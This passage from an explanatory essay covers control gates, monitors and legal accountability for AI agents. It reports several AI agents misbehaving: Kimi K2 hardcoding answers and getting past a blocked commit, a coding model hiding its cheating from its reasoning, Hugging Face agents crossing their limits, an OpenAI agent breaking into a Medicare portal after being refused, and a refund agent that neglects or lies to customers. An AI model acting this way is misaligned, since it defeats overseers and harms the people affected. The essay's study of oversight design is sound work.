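and warns if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which is 0.4 by default. Sato interprets a higher value as meaning that over 40% of the agent's high-confidence requests failed. The formula doesn't quite measure that, because the top line counts all failed requests, including those the agent was unsure about. Suppose an agent makes ten requests, two with high confidence and eight with low. The gate approves both high-confidence requests and refuses one of the others. The ratio is 1/2 = 0.5, so the gate warns of overconfidence although the agent was right both times it was confident. Counting only high-confidence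 failures would fix this.

A harder problem is that the gate's approval doesn't show that an action was appropriate. If the gate's rules covered only the amount, an agent could pay every claim under $500, valid or not, declare a confidence of 0.95 each time, and never trigger the warning. To test the agent's confidence, the firm would have to investigate how many of a sample of paid claims were valid. Sato does advise against granting extra privileges based on declared confidence alone.

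### Does having to declare a reason change what the agent does?

A declaration might improve an agent's behaviour even if nobody reads it. One piece of evidence comes from Kimi K2 Thinking, the model that got around the blocked commit. It had been hardcoding answers, meaning it wrote the expected results into its solution instead of computing them. It stopped doing this when it had to report, on each turn, the risk of hardcoding.

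Several explanations are possible. The requirement may simply have reminded Kimi that hardcoding was unwelcome. Kimi may have expected someone to read its reports, or the report may have influenced the next step, much as the notes inserted into DeepSeek R1's reasoning influenced its answers.

To test whether Kimi behaved better because the declaration reminded it of the risk or because it expected a reader, an investigator could run the task with a reminder but no declaration, with a declaration that Kimi believes nobody will see, and with a declaration about an unrelated risk. If a reminder is enough, an operator could get the same improvement from one line in the agent's instructions as from thousands of declarations. If Kimi behaved better because it expected a reader, the effect might disappear in a system where declarations visibly have no consequences.

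Kimi also had to report on one specific risk. Sato's declaration asks for a goal and a reason, which an agent can supply without considering what might be wrong with its plan. To get the effect seen with Kimi, an operator should probably ask about the risk directly, for example by requiring the refund agent to state any evidence against each claim. Sato's format has a field where this can be added.

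Some agents state the problem with an action and carry on regardless, as at least one of the Hugging Face attackers did. But that agent stated the problem in its own reasoning, not in a declaration to a gate that could have refused the action. A gate can refuse an action because of an honest admission, which is useful for control but also gives the agent a reason not to admit anything. If developers reward agents in training for declarations that pass, an agent might learn to leave out whatever the gate would refuse, as OpenAI's coding model learned to leave its cheating out of its reasoning.

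### Privacy, storage and stock phrases

The reason for a refund is often personal. The agent may have paid because the customer wrote that she was ill and couldn't pay her rent. Sato bars personally identifying information from the goal and the explanation, and suggests that the gate search them for names, email addresses and phone numbers, but admits that this can't catch everything. The rule protects the customer but can make the record less truthful, because the agent has to omit or make vaguer any details behind its decision that would identify her.

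An append-only log also conflicts with a customer's request to erase her data. Sato refers to cryptographic erasure, which generally means encrypting the stored data and destroying the key on request. The entry stays in place, so the log remains intact, but nobody, including the auditor, can read the encrypted data again.

In the 10 June version, operators can in the meantime hide individual declarations from ordinary auditors, so that only the gate's internal audit functions and verified external auditors can see them. Operators have to document the restriction. Hiding records may be reasonable for trade secrets, but an auditor should ask how many are hidden and why.

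Storing the records takes very little disk space, but writing and reviewing them is a bigger problem. Of the 847 proposals in McCann's simulation, the gate allowed 423, refused 312 and sent 112 to a person. In Sato's scheme, an allowed action produces four log entries, a refusal three, and a request that is waiting for a person two. That makes 423 × 4 + 312 × 3 + 112 × 2 = 2,852 entries for the day, plus more when the people reply. If every declaration used its full 1,500 characters for the goal and the explanation, the agent would have to write, and someone would have to review, about 1.27 million characters every day, the length of two or three novels.

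With that much text, the agent will be tempted to write stock phrases and its reviewers to accept them. The agent may write "duplicate charge confirmed, amount within limit" hundreds of times. The repetition is harmless if the agent is applying a simple rule. But if it writes the same phrase whether or not the claim is true, reviewers can't use the phrase to tell true claims from false ones. Sato tries to prevent empty explanations for retries by requiring the agent to name something specific that has changed, such as a field in the gate's refusal, but an agent can meet that requirement by copying the field's name.

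Agents with limited reasoning ability can submit a reduced declaration. In the 10 June version, the agent omits its goal, reason and confidence, and the gate fills in a placeholder goal, a reason of "unspecified" and a confidence of 0.5. The gate also records that it received the reduced form, but an analyst who averaged the confidence column without checking this record would include values that no agent had declared.

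An operator can get more useful declarations by asking the agent for evidence that someone can look up. "Two charges of $480, at 10:02 and 10:03, for one order" is more useful than "The claim is valid" because a person or the gate itself can check the details against the payment history in a few seconds, before the gate releases the money.

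## How can a system limit the actions an agent may propose?

A gate can check the evidence for a refund before the money is sent only if the agent can't send the money itself. Several recent designs therefore allow the model only to propose actions, and a separate component that the model can't control carries them out. If the model makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it, that component can still refuse the bad proposal.

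Eric Drexler set out an earlier version of this principle in his open agency model. In this model, generative models produce several plans for a task, critics help to select one, and separate agents carry it out within a budget and a schedule. The same powerful AI could fill all of these roles. Drexler argued that the arrangement makes plans easier to inspect, because a planner has to write its plan down before another component can act on it. He had large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, while newer designs apply the separation to individual actions, such as issuing a refund.

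### A mandate, a planner and two checks

Haryanto, in *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, a 2026 position paper, describes such a design for fields like finance and medicine. By "intent", Haryanto means a mandate. For the refund agent, the design would work like this:

1. A manager writes the mandate. It contains a goal in ordinary language, hard rules that software can evaluate, guidance for doubtful cases, an expiry date, and the name of the person who decides cases outside its scope. The agent can't create, change or revoke it.
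2. The planner, a language model, picks a mandate that is in force and proposes an action. It attaches a justification that lists the facts it relies on, the records that contain them and the rules it claims to satisfy.
3. The system updates its records and marks any evidence that has gone out of date.
4. Ordinary software applies the hard rules to the proposal and the current records. This is the symbolic check, and it can allow, refuse or escalate.
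5. If the symbolic check allows the proposal, a second language model compares it with the goal and the guidance. This semantic check can turn the approval into a refusal or an escalation, but it never sees a proposal that the symbolic check has stopped, so it can't rescue one.
6. If both checks allow the proposal, the component that ran them, called the enforcer, turns it into concrete operations. The planner can only choose from a fixed list of high-level actions such as "refund this charge", so it can't assemble a forbidden action out of small database changes.

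The order of the checks limits the damage that an unreliable language model can do. If someone manipulates the semantic check, the hard rules still apply.

The system keeps its records as a graph that links each proposal to its mandate and its evidence, with the time of each entry. The graph marks which entries are facts from the firm's own systems and which are summaries or predictions that a model produced. When a fact changes, the software follows the links and marks everything that depended on it as stale. For example, if the planner proposes a refund because the bank shows two charges, and the bank then reverses one, the proposal becomes stale. The enforcer can't pay the refund until the planner has reconsidered the case.

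Suppose the mandate lets the agent refund up to $500, refers larger refunds to the manager, and forbids refunding a charge that the bank has already reversed.

| Proposed refund | Symbolic check | Semantic check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $480 for a duplicate charge | Allows it | Allows it | The enforcer pays |
| $620 for an overcharge | Escalates it, because it is above $500 | Doesn't run | The planner stops, and the manager receives the proposal and its justification |
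| $300 for a charge that the bank has reversed | Refuses it | Doesn't run | The enforcer rejects the proposal |

The guidance could also require the semantic check to escalate a claim if the same customer reports a double charge every month. A fourth refund, for $200, might then go to the manager even if it satisfies every hard rule.

Haryanto requires four properties, called invariants, to hold at all times:

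- No orphan action: every action falls within a mandate that is in force, and both checks have allowed it.
- No stale execution: the evidence for an action is still current when the action goes ahead.
- Mandatory escalation: when a check escalates a proposal, the planner stops and the named person receives the full justification.
- No silent override: the planner can't bypass the enforcer, and every action has a record of its mandate, evidence and checks.

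Nobody has shown that a working system can maintain these properties, because the paper has no implementation and reports no measurements. It proposes tests that would measure things such as the share of unauthorised proposals that get through and the time an auditor needs to reconstruct a decision.

The paper's pseudocode also has some gaps. It logs a decision after releasing the action, although the text requires the record to come first, so a crash between the two steps could leave a payment without a record. It gives the semantic check the planner's justification but not the current evidence, so that check may have to rely on the planner's account of the facts. It also doesn't specify what happens after the manager approves the $620 refund. The first invariant seems to rule out paying it, since the symbolic check never allowed it. The manager could perhaps issue a new mandate for that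 refund alone.

Haryanto also wants the planner to start afresh on each pass, using only the mandate and the current records, so that it can't introduce undeclared goals. This would stop a goal from persisting in the agent's notes, but it wouldn't remove a tendency trained into the model's weights, which are the same on every pass.

### A language with no instruction for acting

McCann builds the separation into a programming language. An agent that runs in an ordinary language such as Python can usually open a network connection or start another program, so a gate covers only the routes its designers thought of. In McCann's language, a program can do any calculation, but it has no instruction for sending an email, reading a file or making a payment. It can only "ask", which produces a proposal. The software that runs the program then calculates

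G(P, i, c) = (d, r)

where P is the set of policies, i is the proposal and c is the recorded context. The result is a decision d, which is to allow, deny or escalate, and a record r, which goes into a ledger.

McCann's reason for checking proposals rather than programs is Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever exceed the refund limit. But checking whether a proposed $480 refund exceeds a $500 limit takes a single comparison.

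McCann proves that no effect occurs unless the policies have allowed it, that every proposal adds exactly one record to the ledger, and that every decision takes a finite time. The Rocq proof checker verified these and other results, 454 theorems in all. The first result follows from the language's rules, because only one rule produces effects and it requires a decision to allow. The third assumes that each policy can be evaluated in finite time. McCann accepts that this part is trivial and presents the contribution as a design that leaves no other route to an effect.

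A proof about a language doesn't guarantee that the software running it is correct, so McCann compared the software with the language described in the proof on more than 70,000 random inputs and found no disagreements. Earlier in development, this work had exposed a mismatch that ordinary tests missed. The guarantee still depends on the operating system, the hardware and the software that connects the verified code to the rest of the system.

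Each decision took about half a millisecond, almost all of it spent writing to the ledger. McCann puts this delay at under 5% of the time an operation takes. That is roughly right for the paper's web requests, which take 10 to 500 milliseconds, and the delay hardly matters for refunds. But the paper's fastest database queries take 1 millisecond, so they would take about 50% longer.

The ledger also lets a firm test a new policy on old proposals. In the simulated refund case, raising the limit from $500 to $1,000 would have allowed 89 of the 312 proposals that the gate refused. This estimate assumes that the agent would have made the same proposals under the new policy, but an agent that gets its first payment approved may well propose something different next. The simulation also counts the gate's decisions rather than the customers' outcomes, so it doesn't show how many of the 200 requests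 the agent handled correctly.

### Paying exactly what was approved

Even if nothing can bypass the gate, the system might approve one payment and make another. Someone could change the recipient after the approval, or two requests could use the same approval at once. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the EBL-Core requirements to prevent this.

Their example is a request to transfer up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency, from a company's treasury to a recipient called Alice. The agent proposes to send her 7,500, and it has to fill in every detail, including the network and the maximum fee, before the system considers the proposal. The system approves it only if it meets four conditions:

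- It stays within the original request.
- It satisfies a root policy, here a maximum of 10,000.
- It satisfies an operational policy, here a maximum of 9,000. This policy can add restrictions to the root policy but can't remove any.
- All the required evidence is valid. Here the evidence has to show that Alice is an approved recipient, that the account holds enough money and that enough people have approved the transfer. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence counts as a failure.

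The approval only produces a record that contains a hash of the exact proposal. Another component uses this record to issue an execution grant, which permits the payment once. When the system uses the grant, it checks that the proposal, policies, evidence and context haven't changed. It then makes the payment and marks the grant as used in a single step that nothing can interrupt. If someone has replaced Alice with Bob, the hash no longer matches and the system refuses the payment.

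Wu and colleagues sketch proofs of six propositions, including that a grant works only for the approved proposal, that an operational policy can never permit what the root policy forbids, and that a grant produces at most one payment. They acknowledge that several of these follow directly from conditions they wrote into the rules.

The paper also tests its rules with a small program, which passed all 49 of its fixed checks. In each of 100 trials, the program received 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, it received a request to use a grant while another request to cancel that grant was under way, and no payment followed a cancellation. These results show that the rules can run as written. The program made no real payments. Separate code rechecked its decisions, but the same team wrote both parts, and the two share some functions.

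The requirement that nothing has changed covers changes made by other approved actions. In the example, the context includes the account's balance of 10,000 and a version number for its ledger. A payment of 7,500 changes both, so any other grant that relied on them stops working. This prevents two separately approved transfers of 7,500 from overdrawing the account. But a firm that pays hundreds of refunds from one account might have to approve each waiting refund again after every payment. It could leave the balance out of the context and the evidence, but it would then lose its protection against overdrawing the account.

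Wu and colleagues explicitly assume that the original request correctly expresses what the person wanted, the evidence is true, the payment component does exactly what the grant permits, and no other route to the money exists. They also state that "intent" in their system means a structured document, not anyone's mental intent.

### Does the request fit the agent's job?

A request can satisfy every specific rule and still have nothing to do with the agent's work. A customer might ask the refund agent to write a school essay. Copty and colleagues try to detect such requests with an "intent profile", which lists the agent's purpose, its permitted tasks, the tools and data it may use, and what it must not do. A language model writes the profile from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and its configuration. The organisation needs to regenerate the profile only when one of these changes.

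A model can use the profile to classify a request before the agent acts, to rewrite or block what the agent reads, to strengthen the agent's standing instructions, or to examine a completed run. Examining a completed run can detect a bad payment but can't prevent it.

Copty and colleagues define an agent as preserving its intent if every step it takes is consistent with its profile. They do not prove that an agent will do this, because a language model has to judge whether each step is consistent. Their evidence comes from three experiments.

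In the first, a model sorted 887 test requests, addressed to 35 invented agents, into four categories: legitimate, out of scope, abusive (a deliberate attempt to use the agent for something else) and malicious. The results are F1 scores, which are high only if the model finds most of the requests in a category and is usually right when it assigns a request to that category. Given the raw policies and configuration, the model had an average F1 score of 45%. Given the profile instead, it averaged 79%, and its score for out-of-scope requests rose from 8% to 76%. The profile was made from the same policies and configuration, so the improvement seems to have come from organising the information.

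Another experiment tested whether rewriting or blocking the input improved the agent's response. A response counted as a success only if the agent fully completed a legitimate request or fully refused any other request.

| Protection | Legitimate requests completed | Out-of-scope requests refused | Abusive requests refused | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 49% | 85% | 44% |
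| DataFilter, which uses no profile | 90% | 67% | 90% | 66% |
| Profile-based rewriting | 91% | 85% | 96% | 66% |

The profile helped most with out-of-scope requests. It was no better than DataFilter against malicious requests, and the agent still complied at least partly with about a third of them. It also reduced the completion of legitimate requests by six percentage points. The agent's responses were simulated, and the same model vetted the test cases, wrote the profiles and rewrote the inputs, which may have favoured this method.

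The remaining experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark built by other researchers, in which software checks whether an attack succeeded. Monitors examined more than 10,000 completed runs, including 2,480 successful attacks. Given a randomly chosen successful attack and a randomly chosen other run, the profile-based monitor ranked the attack higher 94.9% of the time. AlignmentCheck, which compares an agent's actions with the user's request, did so 90.9% of the time.

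With a fixed threshold for raising an alarm, however, AlignmentCheck did better overall. It caught 91.2% of the successful attacks, and 95.9% of its alarms were correct. The profile-based monitor caught 93.3%, but only 75.9% of its alarms were correct. On these figures, the profile-based monitor caught roughly 50 more attacks but raised over 600 more false alarms. Only 97 runs contained no attack, so most of its false alarms must have been for failed attacks, which a security team might still want to see. A different threshold could narrow the gap.

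Copty and colleagues contrast their method with CaMeL, a system that uses the user's trusted request to determine how untrusted data may affect the agent's actions. In the refund case, such a system could stop a sentence in a customer's email from adding a payment to the plan. This control gives firmer guarantees than a model's judgement, but somebody has to specify what the agent may do. Copty and colleagues see their profile as one source of that specification.

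### Where a working gate still fails

All of these designs can enforce a mandate that doesn't match what the person wanted. Wu and colleagues give the example of a payment whose recipient someone misidentified before the approval process began. Their system would detect a later change of recipient but would preserve the original mistake. One objection is that such designs require people to write perfect mandates instead of aligning a model. Haryanto replies that people should make policy decisions anyway, and that a written mandate at least shows who made them. That helps an auditor trace an error, but it doesn't correct the payment or settle who should answer for the error. McCann's ledger lets a firm find some errors in advance by running last month's proposals through a draft mandate.

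A series of harmless steps can also add up to harm. McCann concedes that an agent can carry out a harmful plan if the policies allow each action in it. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, show why checking actions one at a time isn't enough. They call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking a "delegation envelope", and they define the permitted sequences as

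D* = {α : every action in α is permitted, and G(α) holds}

Here α is a sequence of actions and G is a condition on the whole sequence. For example, a company may let an employee draft and approve payments, but forbid her to approve a payment she drafted. For the refund agent, G could limit the total paid for each overcharge. The agent then couldn't get around its $500 limit by splitting a $620 refund into payments of $480 and $140.

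Wu and colleagues' FORGE system enforces such rules using the history of actions across several agents. But someone has to anticipate each harmful combination of actions and write a rule against it. Haryanto leaves open how to detect slower harms, such as a long series of individually sensible recommendations that gradually leaves people less able to do the work themselves.

An agent can satisfy a badly written rule while defeating its purpose. In one of Haryanto's examples, a rule meant to stop a company from running out of cash requires only enough to last 45 minutes. The company has $10,000 in the bank, and the planner proposes hiring 50 engineers at $200,000 a year each. Their salaries would total about $1,140 an hour, so the cash would last nearly nine hours and the proposal satisfies the rule.

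Haryanto expects the semantic check to catch some proposals like this, but describes language models as unreliable judges of safety when the stakes are high. The semantic check can't loosen the hard rules, so its mistakes do little harm when those rules are good, but it is the only protection left when a hard rule is as weak as this one. Haryanto therefore recommends that someone outside the loop review each mandate and that more than one person sign it.

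Finally, reviewers of escalated proposals get tired. In Haryanto's thought experiment, an attacker causes 200 harmless escalations a day. The reviewer checks them properly for the first week and less carefully for the second, then approves a malicious one on day 15. The numbers aren't far-fetched. McCann's simulated gate escalated 112 proposals in a day, which would take one person more than five and a half hours to review at three minutes each.

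Haryanto suggests putting the most serious cases first, delaying unusual ones and requiring a second approval. Armesto and Kolb would have people approve rules instead of individual actions. In their example, an agent may rebook a flight without asking if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra cost is at most $200. This reduces the number of escalations, but nobody looks at the cases the rules allow unless an auditor samples them. The firm therefore has to weigh tiring its reviewers against leaving payments unsupervised, and the right balance probably depends on how easily it can get the money back.

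### Why the gate doesn't reveal the agent's aim

In McCann's formula, the decision depends on the policies, the proposal and the context, but not on the agent's aim. Two agents that make the same proposal in the same circumstances get the same decision, even if one wants to help the customer and the other wants to close the complaint. The gate can therefore stop a $620 payment even when nobody knows why the agent proposed it. But a record of approved proposals is weak evidence that the agent shares the firm's goals. Haryanto's semantic check tests whether the agent's reasons fit the mandate, but a well-chosen false reason would also pass.

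A gate also can't catch an omission, because it checks only what the agent proposes. The vending-machine agent that saved money by leaving refund emails unanswered would have passed every check described here. McCann's ledger records proposals, so it would have no entry for those refunds and would still be complete by its own definition. To catch such omissions, the firm needs a separate rule. For example, ordinary software could send a person any complaint that the agent hasn't dealt with within three days.

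The gate's refusals can still help an investigator. The queue-clearer and the refund-avoider both get 9 units from closing a complaint without paying the customer. If paying the customer and closing the complaint costs 2 units of effort, that option is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to the queue-clearer and −2 to the refund-avoider. Both therefore make the same proposal, which is to close the complaint without paying.

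Suppose the gate blocks any proposal to close a complaint without payment. The queue-clearer then proposes to pay, because paying scores 8 and leaving the complaint open scores 0. The refund-avoider leaves the complaint open, because paying would score −2. The block prevents the same harm in both cases, but the auditor can tell which agent it is only from what it does next.

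## Who answers for an agent's action, and does its intent matter?

Suppose the refund-avoider's gate checks payments and closed complaints but lets emails through. Over a month, the agent falsely tells 100 customers, each overcharged by $480, that their bank has already reversed the charge, and the firm keeps $48,000. When the customers find out, they want their money back and someone to answer for the emails.

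In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The refund agent can meet part of this definition. It can output an explanation and answer questions, although its answers may be made up. A forum can also judge its conduct. But the agent has no money to repay the customers. It is also unclear whether switching it off would be a consequence for the agent in the way a fine is for a company. Retraining it might prevent more false emails, but someone else still has to pay the $48,000.

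Courts have long dealt with actors that aren't human. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan traces such actors over two thousand years, from the Roman *universitas* (a group with its own legal identity) to the corporation, the Hindu idol, the waqf (an Islamic endowment) and the river. All of them acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human in charge. Rajagopalan concludes that making them legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient. If a court declared the refund agent a person, the customers would still need to find someone with money and the authority to change the system.

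### One fraud, five grades of fault

Lawyers grade fault largely by the wrongdoer's state of mind. The first four grades below follow the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, and the fifth requires no particular state of mind. The agent sends the same 100 emails in every row, and only the conduct of the manager who runs it changes.

| Grade | What the manager did | Evidence |
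|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She set up the agent to send false emails so that the firm could keep the money | Her instructions and messages |
| Knowledge | She only wanted a shorter queue, but she read the emails, knew they were false and let the agent carry on | Proof that she opened the emails and the payment records |
| Recklessness | She knew from a test that the agent sometimes invented bank reversals, and launched it anyway | The test report and her decision to launch |
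| Negligence | She never tested the agent, although a reasonable manager would have | Missing tests, and what similar firms do |
| Strict liability | She tested and monitored the agent carefully, and it sent the emails anyway | The emails and the customers' losses |

Fraud generally requires a person who knows that a statement is false or is reckless about whether it is true. The manager may therefore have committed fraud in the first three rows, but probably not in the fourth or fifth. Her state of mind matters much less for repaying the customers than for punishing her. They lost $480 each in every row, and in most legal systems they could recover it without proving fraud, because the firm had no right to the money.

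The table doesn't include the agent's own state of mind. If an auditor proved that the agent aimed to avoid paying refunds, that would explain the emails, but it wouldn't show which row the manager belongs in.

### Risky agents without intentions

The grades cause trouble when a rule requires intent and only a program could have had it. Under US copyright law, for example, damages can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that AI programs, at least those that existed when it was written, don't have intentions as people do. If courts applied rules that require intent literally, anyone who used a program in place of a person might escape liability.

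Ayres and Balkin, of Yale Law School, point out that courts already deal with people whose thoughts they can't read and companies that have no single mind. Courts sometimes ascribe an intention to the actor, and sometimes ignore the actor's real intentions and ask how a reasonable person would have behaved. Ayres and Balkin want courts to use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would require the people who design, maintain and deploy it to take reasonable care.

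In the refund case, the customers wouldn't have to prove that the agent meant to deceive them. A court would ask whether the developer trained the model with reasonable care, whether the vendor tested it for this job, and whether the firm supervised it. Each party's duty would depend on its role, much as it does for companies that jointly make a product. The firm also couldn't get out of a promise by saying it didn't know what its agent was doing. A Connecticut statute that Ayres and Balkin cite lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did.

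They also hold that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI agent. This is the easiest part of their argument to accept. If a clerk had sent the 100 emails as part of his job, the firm would have to answer for them, and the customers are no better off when software sends them instead.

Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness to hold a human liable, Ayres and Balkin would hold the people behind an AI program liable for failing to take reasonable care. They argue that the reasons for considering a human defendant's state of mind don't apply to a program. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online-threat cases to show that the defendant understood he was putting people in fear, because people unsure where the line was might otherwise censor themselves. A program has no liberty to protect and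 doesn't censor itself for fear of prosecution.

A developer worried about paying defamation damages could still make its model refuse to discuss anyone's criminal record, including a politician's real convictions. Ayres and Balkin think a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid discouraging useful innovation. That seems plausible for damages but much less convincing for criminal law, which they include among the areas where liability depends on intent. Convicting the manager of fraud because she skipped a test would punish her for a deception she neither wanted nor knew about.

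The proposal's presumption of intent is also broader than the rule cited to support it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an American summary of the law on civil wrongs, treats someone as having desired a result if he knew it was certain or substantially certain and went ahead. This resembles Ashton's oblique intent. A result can be foreseeable without being nearly certain, so the proposal would let a court ascribe to a program an intention that it wouldn't ascribe to a person in the same position.

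### What if the agent meant it?

Since 2024, researchers have found more behaviour that looks intentional, including some Hugging Face attackers that restated their limits before crossing them. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which autonomous agents kept pursuing goals and formed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and apply their approach to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider.

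An approach summarized by the law firm Jones Walker separates three questions. Status concerns whether something is a legal person, attribution concerns how the law assigns intent and responsibility, and governance covers liability, regulation and insurance. Under this approach, a court could treat the refund agent's emails as intentional deception and attribute them to the agent's firm without calling the agent a person. The court would need evidence of the agent's aim, perhaps from reruns or from Cano Córdoba's intention quotient, which *Towards Responsible AI* recommends for determining responsibility after unintended harm.

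There is a case for treating the people behind an agent more strictly if it caused harm intentionally. An agent that aims to avoid refunds is harder to fix than one that misreads bank records, and a higher penalty would give developers more reason to look for such aims before release.

However, the customers lose the same amount in either case, and the methods for establishing an agent's aim are slow and disputable. A developer that would pay more if its tests revealed a harmful aim also has a reason not to run them. It would probably be better to let victims recover their losses without proving the agent's intent, and to use findings about intent to decide what the developer must fix. Any extra punishment can depend on the ordinary grades of fault. A developer that saw signs of the aim and released the agent anyway was reckless, and one that failed to look for the aim when a reasonable developer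 would have was negligent.

Another response is to prevent such cases by building agents that obey human laws. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should do this because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. This works well for a rule such as "do not enter this system without permission", but it is harder to apply to fraud, because whether a false email is fraudulent depends on what the sender knew, and that is hard to establish for an agent.

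### The Medicare portal

In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, although nobody at the company is known to have wanted it to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the portal denied its request and the agent got around the restriction. OpenAI later wrote that the agent, without an account or password, had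 made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that the breach did not come up when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its own team had documented it. It sent a five-paragraph email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They found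 the email almost 36 hours later, and another week passed before the prime minister's office knew.

OpenAI gave an account by Bovens's definition, though a late one. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company's response hadn't been good enough and that it should have informed those affected much sooner. When a member of parliament asked whether staff had used AI to write the notification, Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. Guardian Australia reported days later, according to Antena 3, that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of it and that people had checked the final version. The committee could question Kwon about this because he held an office and had to return with an answer.

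The government also passed judgement. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct implications as minor.

The consequences were much weaker. In September, *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says* (Combs, 2026) reported that Albanese had promised legal action. By November, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (HeadTopics) was reporting that OpenAI was not expected to face any consequences. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

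There may have been no crime to report. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), relaying Australia's ABC, says that OpenAI probably committed no offence under current law. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, says this is unclear. The likely obstacle is intent, because the basic offence of unauthorised access in Australia's Criminal Code requires a person who intends to cause the access and knows that it is unauthorised. OpenAI is a legal person, but it says it learned of the breach only in August. The agent isn't a person, even if it intended the access in the behavioural sense.

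### Did the agent's motive matter?

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that its models had "attempted to look up answers" and "took actions we did not intend". The second phrase describes OpenAI's intent, not the agent's. The agent continued after a refusal, so it was probably trying to get the data. It may have understood the refusal as a prohibition, or only as a technical obstacle. Investigators could rerun the task, tell the agent clearly that the files are off limits, and see whether it still breaks in.

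The answer would help OpenAI choose a fix, but the motive made little visible difference to how Australia responded. Officials judged the harm by what the agent had accessed, and their proposals concern what companies do. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that one of them is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct, if the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone intended the harm.

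The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". His point is about foreseeability, which is also central to negligence. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of the same general kind, not the exact sequence of events. The question here is whether OpenAI should have expected an agent without the usual safeguards to break into some outside system when it couldn't get an answer, whether or not it could have predicted that the agent would enter a Medicare portal.

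Since the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, it has been much harder for a company to argue that this is too speculative. An incident therefore raises the standard of care for the next developer only if it is published, which is a good reason to require reporting. According to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome such a duty, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone.

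The government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose penalties. Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from those penalties. Reducing punishment in exchange for information seems sensible while outsiders rarely detect such breaches. Qubit quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who argues that fines won't deter very rich companies and that executives should be criminally liable. It also quotes David Shoebridge of the Greens, who objects that the government only promises to consider the toughest measures.

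### Which question does each record answer?

An accountability forum needs facts, and no single record supplies them all.

| Record or control | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which run acted, and who operated it? | Whether anyone authorised the action |
| Delegation chain | Who passed authority to whom, and with what limits? | Whether the agent kept to those limits |
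| Human approval | Who allowed this action? | What that person understood |
| Event log | What happened, and in what order? | Why the agent did it |
| Incident report | When did the affected people find out? | Whether the report is complete |
| Independent investigation | Is the company's own account accurate? | Who should pay |

If the agent's requests had carried an identifier, Services Australia, which runs the portal, could have known whom to call in June. But an agent breaking in has little reason to identify itself, and a hijacked one might present somebody else's identifier. Identifiers work best if websites refuse agents without a valid one, but this makes it harder to use the web anonymously.

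A delegation chain becomes useful when agents hand work to other agents. Suppose a manager authorises the refund agent to pay up to $500, and the refund agent asks a payment agent to send $480 to one card. If the payment agent sends $620, the chain shows that the payment agent exceeded the request. If instead the refund agent asked for $620, the chain shows that it passed on authority it didn't have. The Hugging Face attackers gave one another assignments that no person had authorised. Tracing such an assignment to another agent doesn't settle who should answer for it, so the chain has to end with a person or a company.

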